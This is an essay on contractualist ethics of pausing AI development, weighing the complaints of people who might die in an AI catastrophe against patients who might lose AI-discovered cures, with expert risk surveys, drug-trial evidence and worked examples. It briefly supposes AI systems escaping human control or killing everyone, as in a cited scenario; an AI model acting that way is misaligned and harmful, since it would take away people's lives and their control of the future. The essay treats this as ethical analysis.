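A pause might also postpone a catastrophe without preventing it. If a ten-year pause would have led to the same disaster ten years later, a young person killed because AI development went ahead could complain about losing those ten years, but not about losing the rest of her life.

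### Who would lose most

If the loss is years of life, a healthy child has the strongest complaint. A five-year-old can expect to live roughly seventy more years, and an eighty-year-old fewer than ten. A child with a fatal disease has a weaker complaint than a healthy one because they have less to lose in a catastrophe and might gain a cure from AI.

The strength of a victim's complaint may depend on more than the years of life she loses. A twenty-year-old has started a degree, a relationship or a career, so someone who cares more about unfinished projects might give her the strongest complaint. A catastrophe also destroys things that normally outlast a person. A novelist who dies of cancer leaves books that others can read, and a parent usually leaves living children. Victims can cite these losses because they are personal, but contractualism doesn't let the novelist add that the end of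 literature is bad in itself.

How the victim dies matters too. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligent AI killing everyone on Earth over the course of a week, for reasons people never understand. Torres is sceptical that this will happen and uses the scenario only to ask what would be bad about it. A week is long enough for a child to be in pain and to see her parents die. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) writes that experts mainly worry that people will turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A disease engineered with AI's help could be as painful as the diseases AI is supposed to cure, while other deaths might be quick. For a healthy child, though, losing decades of life probably matters more than how painful her death is.

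### What the experts estimated

Estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, run from a small fraction of one percent to near certainty. They differ partly because some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Scribner collects several guesses. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10 to 25 percent, and Elon Musk about 20 percent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

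A safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Surveys rely less on a few famous people, but their wording still matters. In a large 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. People at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent in response to a similar question. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap, but AI had also advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.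 None of these figures is a probability of dying, since people could lose control of their future and still live to old age.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, the experts assumed that companies and governments would carry on as usual, then divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur between 2025 and 2030 (MIT FutureTech). They gave the worst level, "catastrophic", a chance of more than 10 percent for 18 of the risks. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the research, that level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

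Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. Other things being equal, the child's complaint is more than 160 times as heavy on the first estimate as on the second.

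*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know machine learning well but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This is a reason not to assume that the typical researcher's answer about AI risk comes from studying the problem. But the people who have studied it most were often already worried, so their answers aren't a neutral sample either.

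### How much of the risk a pause would remove

Almost all of these estimates concern *p*, the risk if development goes ahead, but the complaint depends on *p* − *q*. The closest recent evidence about that difference comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel. The panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. For each of two possible worlds, the experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow world, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

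| Catastrophe by | Slow progress (median) | Rapid progress (median) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

The differences in the last column are only a rough guide to the risk that a pause would remove, because slow progress isn't the same as a pause. Progress might be slow because the research turned out to be hard, whereas a pause could end with companies ready to deploy powerful systems all at once. Still, some of the experts' reasoning applies to a pause. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt, and a pause would give them more time. Each difference is also the gap between two medians, which may not equal the gap that a typical expert would give.

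The child's own chance of dying is also lower than these figures. If a catastrophe killed just over 10 percent of people, she would have about a one in ten chance of being among them. Taken at face value, the 8-point difference by 2100 therefore means between 0.8 and 8 points of extra risk for her. But a child who is five in 2026 will be 79 in 2100, so she would lose few years of life in a catastrophe near the end of the century. The figures for 2050, when she will be 29, are more relevant to her complaint, and they imply between 0.4 and 4 points of extra risk.

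The same survey raises an awkward question for ex post contractualists who discount complaints according to the chance that anyone dies. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a single death from an AI accident is more likely still. A nearly certain accident could therefore give rise to a stronger complaint than a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, provided that a pause would prevent the accident. The strongest complaint against proceeding might then belong to someone who dies because an AI system makes a mistake in a power grid or a hospital, while almost everyone else is fine.

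### Accepting a 2 percent risk again and again

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, says he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2 percent in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this probability his "Faust parameter". Some readers took it for his estimate of the actual risk. When a commentator asked about that, Aaronson also gave a figure of about 2 percent for the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

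Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, defines the parameter more broadly, as the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. He doesn't give his own number, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Under either definition, a Faust parameter describes what one person would accept. Aaronson can't decide for a five-year-old how much of her life the answers to humanity's greatest questions are worth, and Häggström notes that nobody has obtained democratic consent to take such a risk on everyone's behalf.

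Aaronson has a better argument for proceeding, which is that the child would also face serious risks without AI. Even before the recent advances in AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2 percent because of dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. If AI prevented some of those disasters, her complaint should take account of that, because it makes no difference to her which catastrophe kills her.

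The institute's experts don't seem to expect AI to reduce the total risk of catastrophe, however. If AI progress is rapid, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. If it is slow, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent and attribute roughly 30 percent of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7 percent. Combining medians like this is crude, but it suggests that rapid progress would roughly double the total risk.

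Häggström's main warning is about repetition. If 2 percent is an acceptable risk for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one, and for every other company's models. If each of *n* releases has a 2 percent chance of ending in extinction, given that people have survived the earlier ones, the total risk is

1 − 0.98^*n*.

The total risk is about 18 percent after 10 releases and 51 percent after 35. For the total over 35 releases to stay at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

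The calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the only danger is that a certain training method doesn't make AI systems safe, and there is a 2 percent chance that it doesn't and the first release kills everyone. If people survive that release, they learn that the method works, and the next 34 add no risk. The total risk could be between 2 and 51 percent, depending on how much the releases have in common. Many releases will also carry much less than a 2 percent risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

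Still, contractualists have a particular reason to take Häggström's warning seriously, because Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single acts. A principle that lets any developer impose a 2 percent risk with each release exposes the child to the combined risk of all the releases. If she may object only to the latest release, her complaint will always seem modest.

### If the catastrophe never happens

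Most estimates imply that there probably won't be a catastrophe. If there isn't one, would the people who lived through the danger have anything to complain about?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Suppose instead that he jumps without asking and lands safely. The passengers still seem to have a serious complaint, even though they are unhurt and the jump saved them time. On Suikkanen's view, being exposed to a risk is itself a burden, so a developer who risks everyone's lives owes them some justification even if no one is hurt.

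Another of Häggström's examples suggests the opposite. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but they couldn't rule it out and went ahead anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. If exposure to a risk is a harm in itself, the physicists harmed more than two billion people. Yet most of those people never heard about the danger, and it made none of their lives worse. It seems more accurate to say that the physicists acted recklessly and were lucky.

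Zameska's work suggests a way to accept both judgments. He calls a position affected by an act "definite" if someone certainly occupies it, as in his revolver case, and "indefinite" if it may be empty, as in his box case. Zameska doesn't discuss AI, but everyone alive today occupies a definite position with respect to it. Others are taking risks with their lives, so they can demand a justification now, whether or not exposure to those risks has harmed them. If this is right, a contractualist can criticise the gamble without counting exposure as a separate harm. Counting it wouldn't clearly favour either policy anyway, since people who live through a pause also risk falling ill before there is a cure.

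The nuclear test also makes it harder to apply Steuwer's view to AI. The physicists' doubt was only ignorance, which on his view does not weaken a complaint. Some of the uncertainty about AI may be of the same kind. If today's training methods are bound to produce systems that kill everyone, people now alive are doomed in Steuwer's sense and each has a complaint of full weight, whereas nobody has one if the methods are safe. A figure such as 5 percent may then be the probability that the complaint exists, and a contractualist still has to decide how to act without knowing whether it does.

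### People who would never be born

Many people think extinction would be terrible mainly because of everyone who would never live. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, more than a million times the number alive now. If potential people could complain, their complaints might seem to outweigh the child's.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that they can't. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four reasons for thinking it wrong:

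1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people to suffer or die.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

She concludes that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Someone who never exists can't raise the first, and the second isn't any particular person's objection. Zameska's argument also counts against the first, because he holds that an empty position provides no reasons. The position of a person whom extinction prevents from existing is empty in exactly those futures where extinction happens.

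Torres classifies contractualism as an "equivalence view", on which extinction is wrong only if there is something wrong with how it comes about. If everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity would disappear and nobody would have a complaint. Torres contrasts this with "further-loss views", on which it is also bad that there would be no more people. Parfit, for instance, thought that the difference between a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first disaster. A contractualist who compares only the strongest individual complaints sees almost no difference between the two disasters, since a child who dies in either loses the same life.

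In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick, who reaches a similar conclusion, both assume that never existing can't harm a merely possible person. But even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right to doubt this, the strongest-complaint rule does little to help opponents of proceeding. Whatever a society does, countless possible people will never exist, and each of them misses out on a whole life. If they all have complaints, there is an equally strong complaint against every policy, including proceeding and pausing. Extinction would be worse only because it leaves out more possible people, which matters only to someone willing to add complaints up.

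Finneron-Burns argues in her Oxford thesis, *What we owe to future people*, that contractualism can include people who will exist. But policies affect who gets born. A long pause would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so someone born in 2080 after AI development went ahead might never have existed if it had paused. It is then hard to see how she could be worse off than she would have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Finneron-Burns argues that contractualism avoids it. One explanation is that the reasons contractualism considers are generic, so anyone alive in 2080 will have reason not to die young, whoever she turns out to be.

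If only people who will exist can complain, a girl born in 2035 who dies in an AI catastrophe in 2045 counts as much as a child alive today. A contractualist can't oppose AI development on behalf of the 10^16 possible people who would never be born after a catastrophe. Häggström now avoids that argument too, calling it an impractical detour when AI might kill the people who are already here.

If contractualists leave out people who are never born, they could, strangely, find fewer people with an objection to a catastrophe that kills everyone than to one that leaves a few survivors. The survivors' descendants would grow up in the ruins and could complain about the catastrophe for centuries, but extinction would leave no descendants to complain.

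## What a patient could object to in a pause

The catastrophe victim's complaint is about something that AI does to her. The patient's is about a medicine that doesn't exist in the world where she dies, so it is harder to establish. Four things must be true for a pause to cost her her life:

1. If development had gone ahead, AI would have led researchers to a drug for her disease.
2. The drug would have passed its clinical trials.
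3. It would have reached her in time and worked for her.
4. Because of the pause, at least one of these steps fails or comes too late.

Her chance of dying because of the pause is the product

*b* = *P*(found) × *P*(passes) × *P*(reaches her) × *P*(pause breaks the chain),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeed. Her ex ante complaint is *b* × *L*, with *L* again standing for what she would lose. Like the catastrophe victim's formula, this one isn't Scanlon's own.

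Only the second step has good statistics. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a list of medicines made with AI, gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 70 percent of drugs get through phase 1, which tests safety in 20 to 100 people. Of those, about 33 percent get through phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works. Of those, 25 to 30 percent succeed in phase 3, which compares the drug with the alternatives in up to 3,000 patients. Multiplying the three rates gives a drug that enters human trials about a 6 percent chance of passing all three phases.

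Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI finds a promising drug for the patient's disease, a 40 percent chance that a successful drug reaches her in time and works, and a 50 percent chance that a pause would prevent this. These three numbers are made up. Then

*b* = 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.006,

or 0.6 percent. If the drug would have given her ten more years, her expected loss is about 22 days.

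Her complaint is stronger if researchers have several drugs to test. If ten drugs each have an independent 6 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 46 percent, and *b* rises to 4.6 percent. But drugs for the same disease often act on the same protein, and if that protein turns out not to affect the disease, they will all fail.

### The lung drug that AI designed

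The best-known trial of an AI-designed drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. About 5 million people worldwide have the disease, and their lung function declines continuously and irreversibly, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a statement from the hospital that led the trial. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target and then to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that it took about 18 months to get from identifying the target to choosing a candidate drug, compared with an industry standard of three to five years.

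*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 71 adults in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the patients kept taking their usual medicines, and the rare side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

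The main evidence that the drug works is a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. This capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Doctors usually regard a change of about 80 millilitres as large enough to matter to a patient.

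This result is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive" and that the investigators called for longer trials with more varied patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in a phase 3 trial had received the drug.

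A phase 3 trial can involve a lot of work. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant, a rival drug for the same disease, on about 1,255 adults and measured their lung capacity after 52 weeks. Both doses slowed the decline in lung capacity compared with a placebo, but only the lower dose's effect was statistically significant. If admilparant reaches patients first, someone who would do equally well on either drug loses nothing when rentosertib arrives late.

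Rentosertib also shows why the fourth step matters. The drug already exists, and doctors can test it without a more capable AI system, so a pause that covers only the most capable systems would hardly delay it. A patient waiting for rentosertib so has almost no complaint against such a pause. The better the evidence that a particular drug will save a patient, the further along in development it probably is, and the less it depends on AI that nobody has built yet. If a patient does have a complaint, it is more likely to concern a drug that nobody has thought of yet, whose chance of saving her is much harder to estimate.

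### Approvals and failures

In September 2026, Westlake University in Hangzhou announced that China had conditionally approved mprosevir, the first innovative drug developed in the country with AI assistance. *Primer fármaco innovador de China desarrollado con ayuda de la IA* (2026) reports that it treats mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults and took three and a half years from discovery to the end of its trials.

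AI contributed substantially to the early work. The team first narrowed a library of 49 billion compounds to just over a hundred. 刘 (2026) reports in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, a Chinese newspaper interview with the team, that an AI model then picked nine of these to make and test, and six strongly blocked the viral protein. Without the model, the researchers would have had to make and test all the hundred-odd compounds.

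The whole wait was longer than three and a half years, though. According to 潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), a Chinese news report, the team formed in March 2020 and took only six months to go from cloning the protein to choosing its candidate. Two years of refining and testing followed. Approval came about six and a half years after the team formed, and by then other drugs that block the same protein were already on the market. Choosing the molecule faster could not have saved a COVID patient who died in 2021.

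In the United States, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA should decide on in mid-March 2027. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 patients. In a direct comparison, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 14 percent on an existing pill. But the company that discovered zasocitinib combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. It also treats a disease that rarely kills anyone, so it is weak evidence of how many people might die because of a pause.

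Other candidates have failed, including a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau writes that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last in later trials. If it doesn't, AI has mainly improved the chance of finding a drug to test, and has improved the patient's chance of surviving much less.

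### Waiting for the trials

Ding Sheng, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's pharmacy school, thinks this is already happening. In an interview for 母 (2026), *AI制药能改变创新药“三个十定律”吗* ("Can AI drug development change the 'three tens' rule for new drugs?"), he says that AI generates molecules faster and faster but the failure rate in later stages hasn't fallen, so more molecules mean more failures. The rule is that a new drug takes ten years and a billion dollars to develop, with a success rate below 10 percent.

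The time saved so far supports his doubt. Insilico Medicine cut the early work on rentosertib by one and a half to three and a half years, but Bilodeau says the whole process can take up to 15 years. By the FDA's figures, the three phases of human trials alone take roughly two to seven years, and the agency's review starts only after that.

The same problem arises throughout medical research. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects estimates of how much various tools speed up research, ranging from 1.3 to 300 times for mental work and from no gain to 100 times for physical work. It also gives experts' timelines for whole projects, including two of different lengths in which the experiments took about a third of the time. Even if AI made every other step instant, those two projects could finish only about three times as fast. Laboratory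 robots could shorten the experiments too, but they can't shorten a year of observing patients' lungs.

AI could still speed up parts of a trial. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, a system that ranks trials by how well they suit a particular patient. Finding enough suitable patients is a bottleneck, and trials account for more than half of the cost of a new drug. A more capable AI might also choose much better targets. If it doubled the 6 percent success rate, it would double the patient's chance of a cure without shortening any trial. If a drug's effect were large enough, researchers could demonstrate it with fewer patients in less time. This is the main reason to think the record so far understates what a patient might lose in a pause.

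The length of drug trials affects who can complain about a pause. Someone with two years to live can benefit only from a drug already in trials or about to enter them, and a pause would hardly affect those drugs. A person who will need treatment in the 2030s or 2040s, and who may be healthy today, has more to lose, because a pause could delay the discovery of a drug that would have been ready by then.

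### The 170,000 deaths a day

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a population of about eight billion, means the average person has roughly a 0.75 percent chance of dying in any one year. If AI would otherwise have prevented every death, a one-year pause would raise that person's chance of dying before the cures arrive by at most about 0.75 percentage points. The increase would be several times larger for an eighty-year-old.

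AI wouldn't prevent every death immediately, however. Bostrom admits that systems close to general human ability but not yet fully deployed are unlikely to bring large falls in mortality quickly, because medicines must pass trials and then take time to reach people around the world. But his timing models assume that mortality drops as soon as someone successfully launches a superintelligence. Such a system might invent far better treatments, but people would presumably still want to test them before giving them to billions of patients.

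The delay also means that many victims of a pause would die after it ended. Suppose AI would have sharply reduced death rates from 2045, and a two-year pause beginning in 2027 delays this to 2047. The people who die because of the pause are mostly those who die in 2045 and 2046. Most of the people who die in 2027 and 2028 would have died anyway, so multiplying 170,000 daily deaths by the number of days in the pause is misleading about who loses out, even if the total is about right.

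Each victim could lose far more than ten years of life. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation treatments could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, and someone who died just before the treatments arrived would lose centuries. No drug trial offers evidence about losses this large, but if *L* is 1,400 years, even a very small *b* produces a large complaint.

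### Who has most to gain from speed

Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people should, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for safer technology. Bostrom concludes that prioritarianism, the common view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, strengthens the case for speed.

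Contractualists can accept something similar, since Scanlon also thinks it matters how badly off a person would be. A very poor patient who would die at forty might therefore have a stronger complaint than a rich one who would lose the same number of years.

But the people who most need speed aren't always the ones who would benefit from it. The very sick may die before any new drug finishes its trials. Poor patients often get new medicines last, which lowers the third probability in the chain. Bostrom considers a different doubt, that the poor have time to wait because they are younger on average. He replies that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even after allowing for age. This answers the doubt about age but doesn't address the delay in getting medicines to the poor.

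It is also unclear whether an old person or a young one is worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of counting years of life:

- *Remaining years.* People with less time left are worse off. This gives extra weight to the old, who generally want speed.
- *Years already lived.* People who have lived longer are better off, so the young get extra weight.
- *Total years.* People whose whole lives will be shorter are worse off. In rich countries, children can expect decades of medical progress, so Bostrom thinks this measure favours older people overall and supports speed. He finds its effect in poor countries unclear, because so many children there die early.
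- *Full cup.* Dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. This favours the young, who might not reach seventy, and supports a longer delay.

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill them both at thirty. There is one dose of a treatment that would let either live to fifty. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. The example is persuasive, but both patients would die at the same age without the dose, so it doesn't settle whether a ten-year-old has a stronger claim than someone of seventy.

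Bostrom also rejects the full cup view, though he sees its appeal. On this view, an early launch risks depriving the young of a normal life, while the old have already had one and lose little whatever happens. The centuries of extra life that AI might bring also count for much less. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable after seventy mainly because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which he hopes AI would cure. Even now, many old people value their time highly. In one study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

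The dispute matters less to a contractualist than to Bostrom, who wants to know which timing is best for the whole population. It therefore matters to him whether millions of old people count for more than millions of young ones. Under the strongest-complaint rule, one person's complaint is enough, and that person doesn't have to be old. We can compare the ten-year-old in his example with two other people, each of whom would die at 75.

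| Years | Ten-year-old who will die at 30 | 55-year-old who will die at 75 | Healthy ten-year-old who will die at 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| Already lived | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| Short of seventy | 40 | 0 | 0 |

On every measure, the sick child is the worst off of the three or tied for worst. He also has twenty years in which researchers could find and test a treatment. A young person with a slow but fatal disease may therefore have the strongest complaint against a pause. The full cup view, which Bostrom treats as a reason for delay, strengthens that complaint.

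### A victim nobody can name

If a child dies because Frick's risky vaccine fails, her parents know that the safe vaccine would have saved her, but the family of someone who dies because of a pause may never learn that the pause made any difference.

Suppose that a cure for pulmonary fibrosis arrives in 2040. To show that an earlier cure would have saved a woman who died in 2038, someone would have to prove that researchers would have found the drug sooner without a pause, that it would have passed its trials before she died, and that she would have responded to it. Nobody can rerun history to check the first two. Even the third is hard to prove, because trials compare groups. In the rentosertib trial, patients on the highest dose did better on average, but no one can tell how a particular placebo patient would have done on the drug.

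Which drug a laboratory finds can depend on who happens to join it or which experiment someone tries first. If those events never take place, there may be no fact about which patients the drug would have saved. On Steuwer's view, such a victim looks more luckless than doomed, since "the patient whom the missing drug would have saved" doesn't pick out any particular person. Steuwer doesn't discuss delayed research, though, and part of the uncertainty is only ignorance of existing facts, such as whether blocking TNIK helps people with this disease.

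The patient can still have a complaint, because contractualism doesn't require anyone to know her name. Her ex ante complaint already allows for the uncertainty. Ex post discounting asks instead how likely it is that anyone dies because of the pause. For a common disease, somebody would almost certainly be ill at the right time to benefit from an earlier cure, so the 40 percent in the example drops out and the chance becomes 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.5 = 1.5 percent. If the same figures applied independently to 200 diseases, the chance that a pause delayed at least one cure would be

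1 − 0.985^200 ≈ 95 percent.

The chances of a cure for each disease aren't fully independent, since AI might disappoint across medicine. But with enough diseases and a long enough pause, the complaint of whoever dies for lack of a cure could approach full weight, although each patient's chance of being that person stays small. The government could then truthfully tell every bereaved family that their relative would probably have died anyway, while knowing it was almost certain that at least one of those relatives would have lived without the pause.

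## Comparing the two strongest complaints

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a choice much like the one between a dying patient and the victims of an AI catastrophe. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who each have a one in a million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe that would kill the whole country. The research would halve that chance, which saves 50 lives on average, compared with about ten for the treatment.

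Curran argues that people who refuse to add up complaints should treat the patients, whether they assess complaints ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, each patient has almost a whole life at stake, while each citizen has one two-millionth of a life. Ex post, either the whole country dies or nobody does, so Arthur must discount even the worst-off citizen's complaint by 99.99995 percent. He also could not justify letting the patients die by telling them that he expected to save fifty others, because fifty is only an average across those outcomes and he was almost certain that his money would save nobody.

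Someone might object that Arthur's risk is unrealistically small. Curran replies that what matters is how much of a risk he can remove, and she doubts that anyone can control the far future much. A pause might do more for people alive now. If it removed a 10 percent risk, it would reduce each person's chance of dying by 200,000 times as much as Arthur's donation would. It would then no longer be obvious whose complaint is stronger.

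### A patient and a young adult

The following example and its numbers are invented. Proceeding with AI development has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone soon after the decision, and a ten-year pause removes that risk completely. A patient has two years left to live, or twenty with a cure. If there is no catastrophe, proceeding gives her a 30 percent chance of the cure, and a pause gives her none. A young adult has fifty years left under either policy unless a catastrophe kills him. He gets nothing from AI in this example, although in reality it might lengthen his life too.

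| If development goes ahead | Chance | Patient's years (proceed / pause) | Young adult's years (proceed / pause) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0 / 2 | 0 / 50 |
| No catastrophe, cure | 27% | 20 / 2 | 50 / 50 |
| No catastrophe, no cure | 63% | 2 / 2 | 50 / 50 |

If each complaint is measured in expected years of life, and *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, the young adult's ex ante complaint against proceeding is

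50 − 50(1 − *p*) = 50*p*,

and the patient's ex ante complaint against the pause is

(1 − *p*)(0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2) − 2 = 5.4 − 7.4*p*.

At a 10 percent risk, the young adult loses 5.0 expected years from proceeding and the patient loses 4.66 from the pause, so an ex ante contractualist would pause. At a 5 percent risk, the young adult loses 2.5 years and the patient loses 5.03, so the contractualist would proceed. The two complaints are equal at a risk *p* of about 9.4 percent, where 50*p* = 5.4 − 7.4*p*.

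Small changes in the assumptions would reverse the result at 10 percent. The two complaints differ by about four months of life, and the patient would have the stronger one if her chance of a cure were 33 percent instead of 30. She would also have it if her years counted for 8 percent more than the young adult's because she is so much worse off, and Scanlon accepts that how badly off someone is can affect the strength of their complaint. But a child with seventy years left would have more to lose than the young adult, which would lower the break-even risk to 7 percent.

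The table also shows that the patient and the young adult would never disagree if they knew what was going to happen. If a catastrophe were coming, both would be better off with a pause. If it weren't, proceeding would help the patient or make no difference to her, and the young adult would lose nothing. Their complaints conflict only because nobody knows which future will occur, and the two have different amounts to lose in each.

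### Counting whoever loses most

In a catastrophe, the young adult loses fifty years of life. Ex post discounting multiplies this loss by the chance that anyone suffers it, so the strongest complaint against proceeding is 0.1 × 50 = 5.0 years. This equals his ex ante complaint, because his chance of dying equals the chance that anyone dies.

The complaint against the pause depends on how the patients' chances are connected. Suppose there are many patients like the one in the example, and all their cures depend on a single breakthrough. Either everyone who is ill gets a cure or nobody does, and the strongest complaint is

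0.9 × 0.3 × 18 = 4.86.

The ex post complaint against the pause is slightly stronger than the ex ante complaint of 4.66. Ex ante, a patient weighing her own prospects has to subtract the 10 percent chance that proceeding would cost her the two years she has left. Ex post, there is nothing to subtract, because nobody has a complaint against the pause if proceeding would have killed everyone.

Now suppose the cures succeed or fail separately, perhaps because the patients have different diseases. With *n* patients, the chance that at least one would have been cured, if there is no catastrophe, is 1 − 0.7^*n*, and the strongest complaint is

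0.9 × (1 − 0.7^*n*) × 18.

For one patient this is still 4.86. It is 8.26 for two and 15.7 for ten, and it approaches 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 as the number grows. Adding a second patient therefore reverses the verdict, even though she doesn't change anyone else's prospects.

Most real cases would fall in between. For example, AI might first have to produce a general advance in biology, after which each patient's treatment would work or fail separately. If the advance has a 50 percent chance and each treatment then has a 60 percent chance, every patient still has a 30 percent chance of a cure. But with many patients, somebody is almost sure to be cured if the advance comes, so the strongest complaint is 0.9 × 0.5 × 18 = 8.1. For the pause to be favoured at a 10 percent risk, the shared advance would have to be less than 31 percent likely. Since it can't be less likely than each patient's 30 percent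 chance of a cure, patients' outcomes would have to be almost perfectly correlated. Ex post discounting therefore nearly always favours proceeding in this example.

### Why correlation drives the verdict

The AI catastrophe is a correlated risk, meaning that it strikes either everyone or no one. If each person in a large population instead faced the same 10 percent chance of dying independently, at least one young adult would almost certainly lose fifty years. Some patients would almost certainly survive, so the complaint against the pause would be slightly stronger as well.

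| | Cures succeed together | Cures succeed separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Deaths happen together** | 5.0 against proceeding, 4.86 against pausing | 5.0 against proceeding, 16.2 against pausing |
| **Deaths happen separately** | 50 against proceeding, 5.4 against pausing | 50 against proceeding, 18 against pausing |

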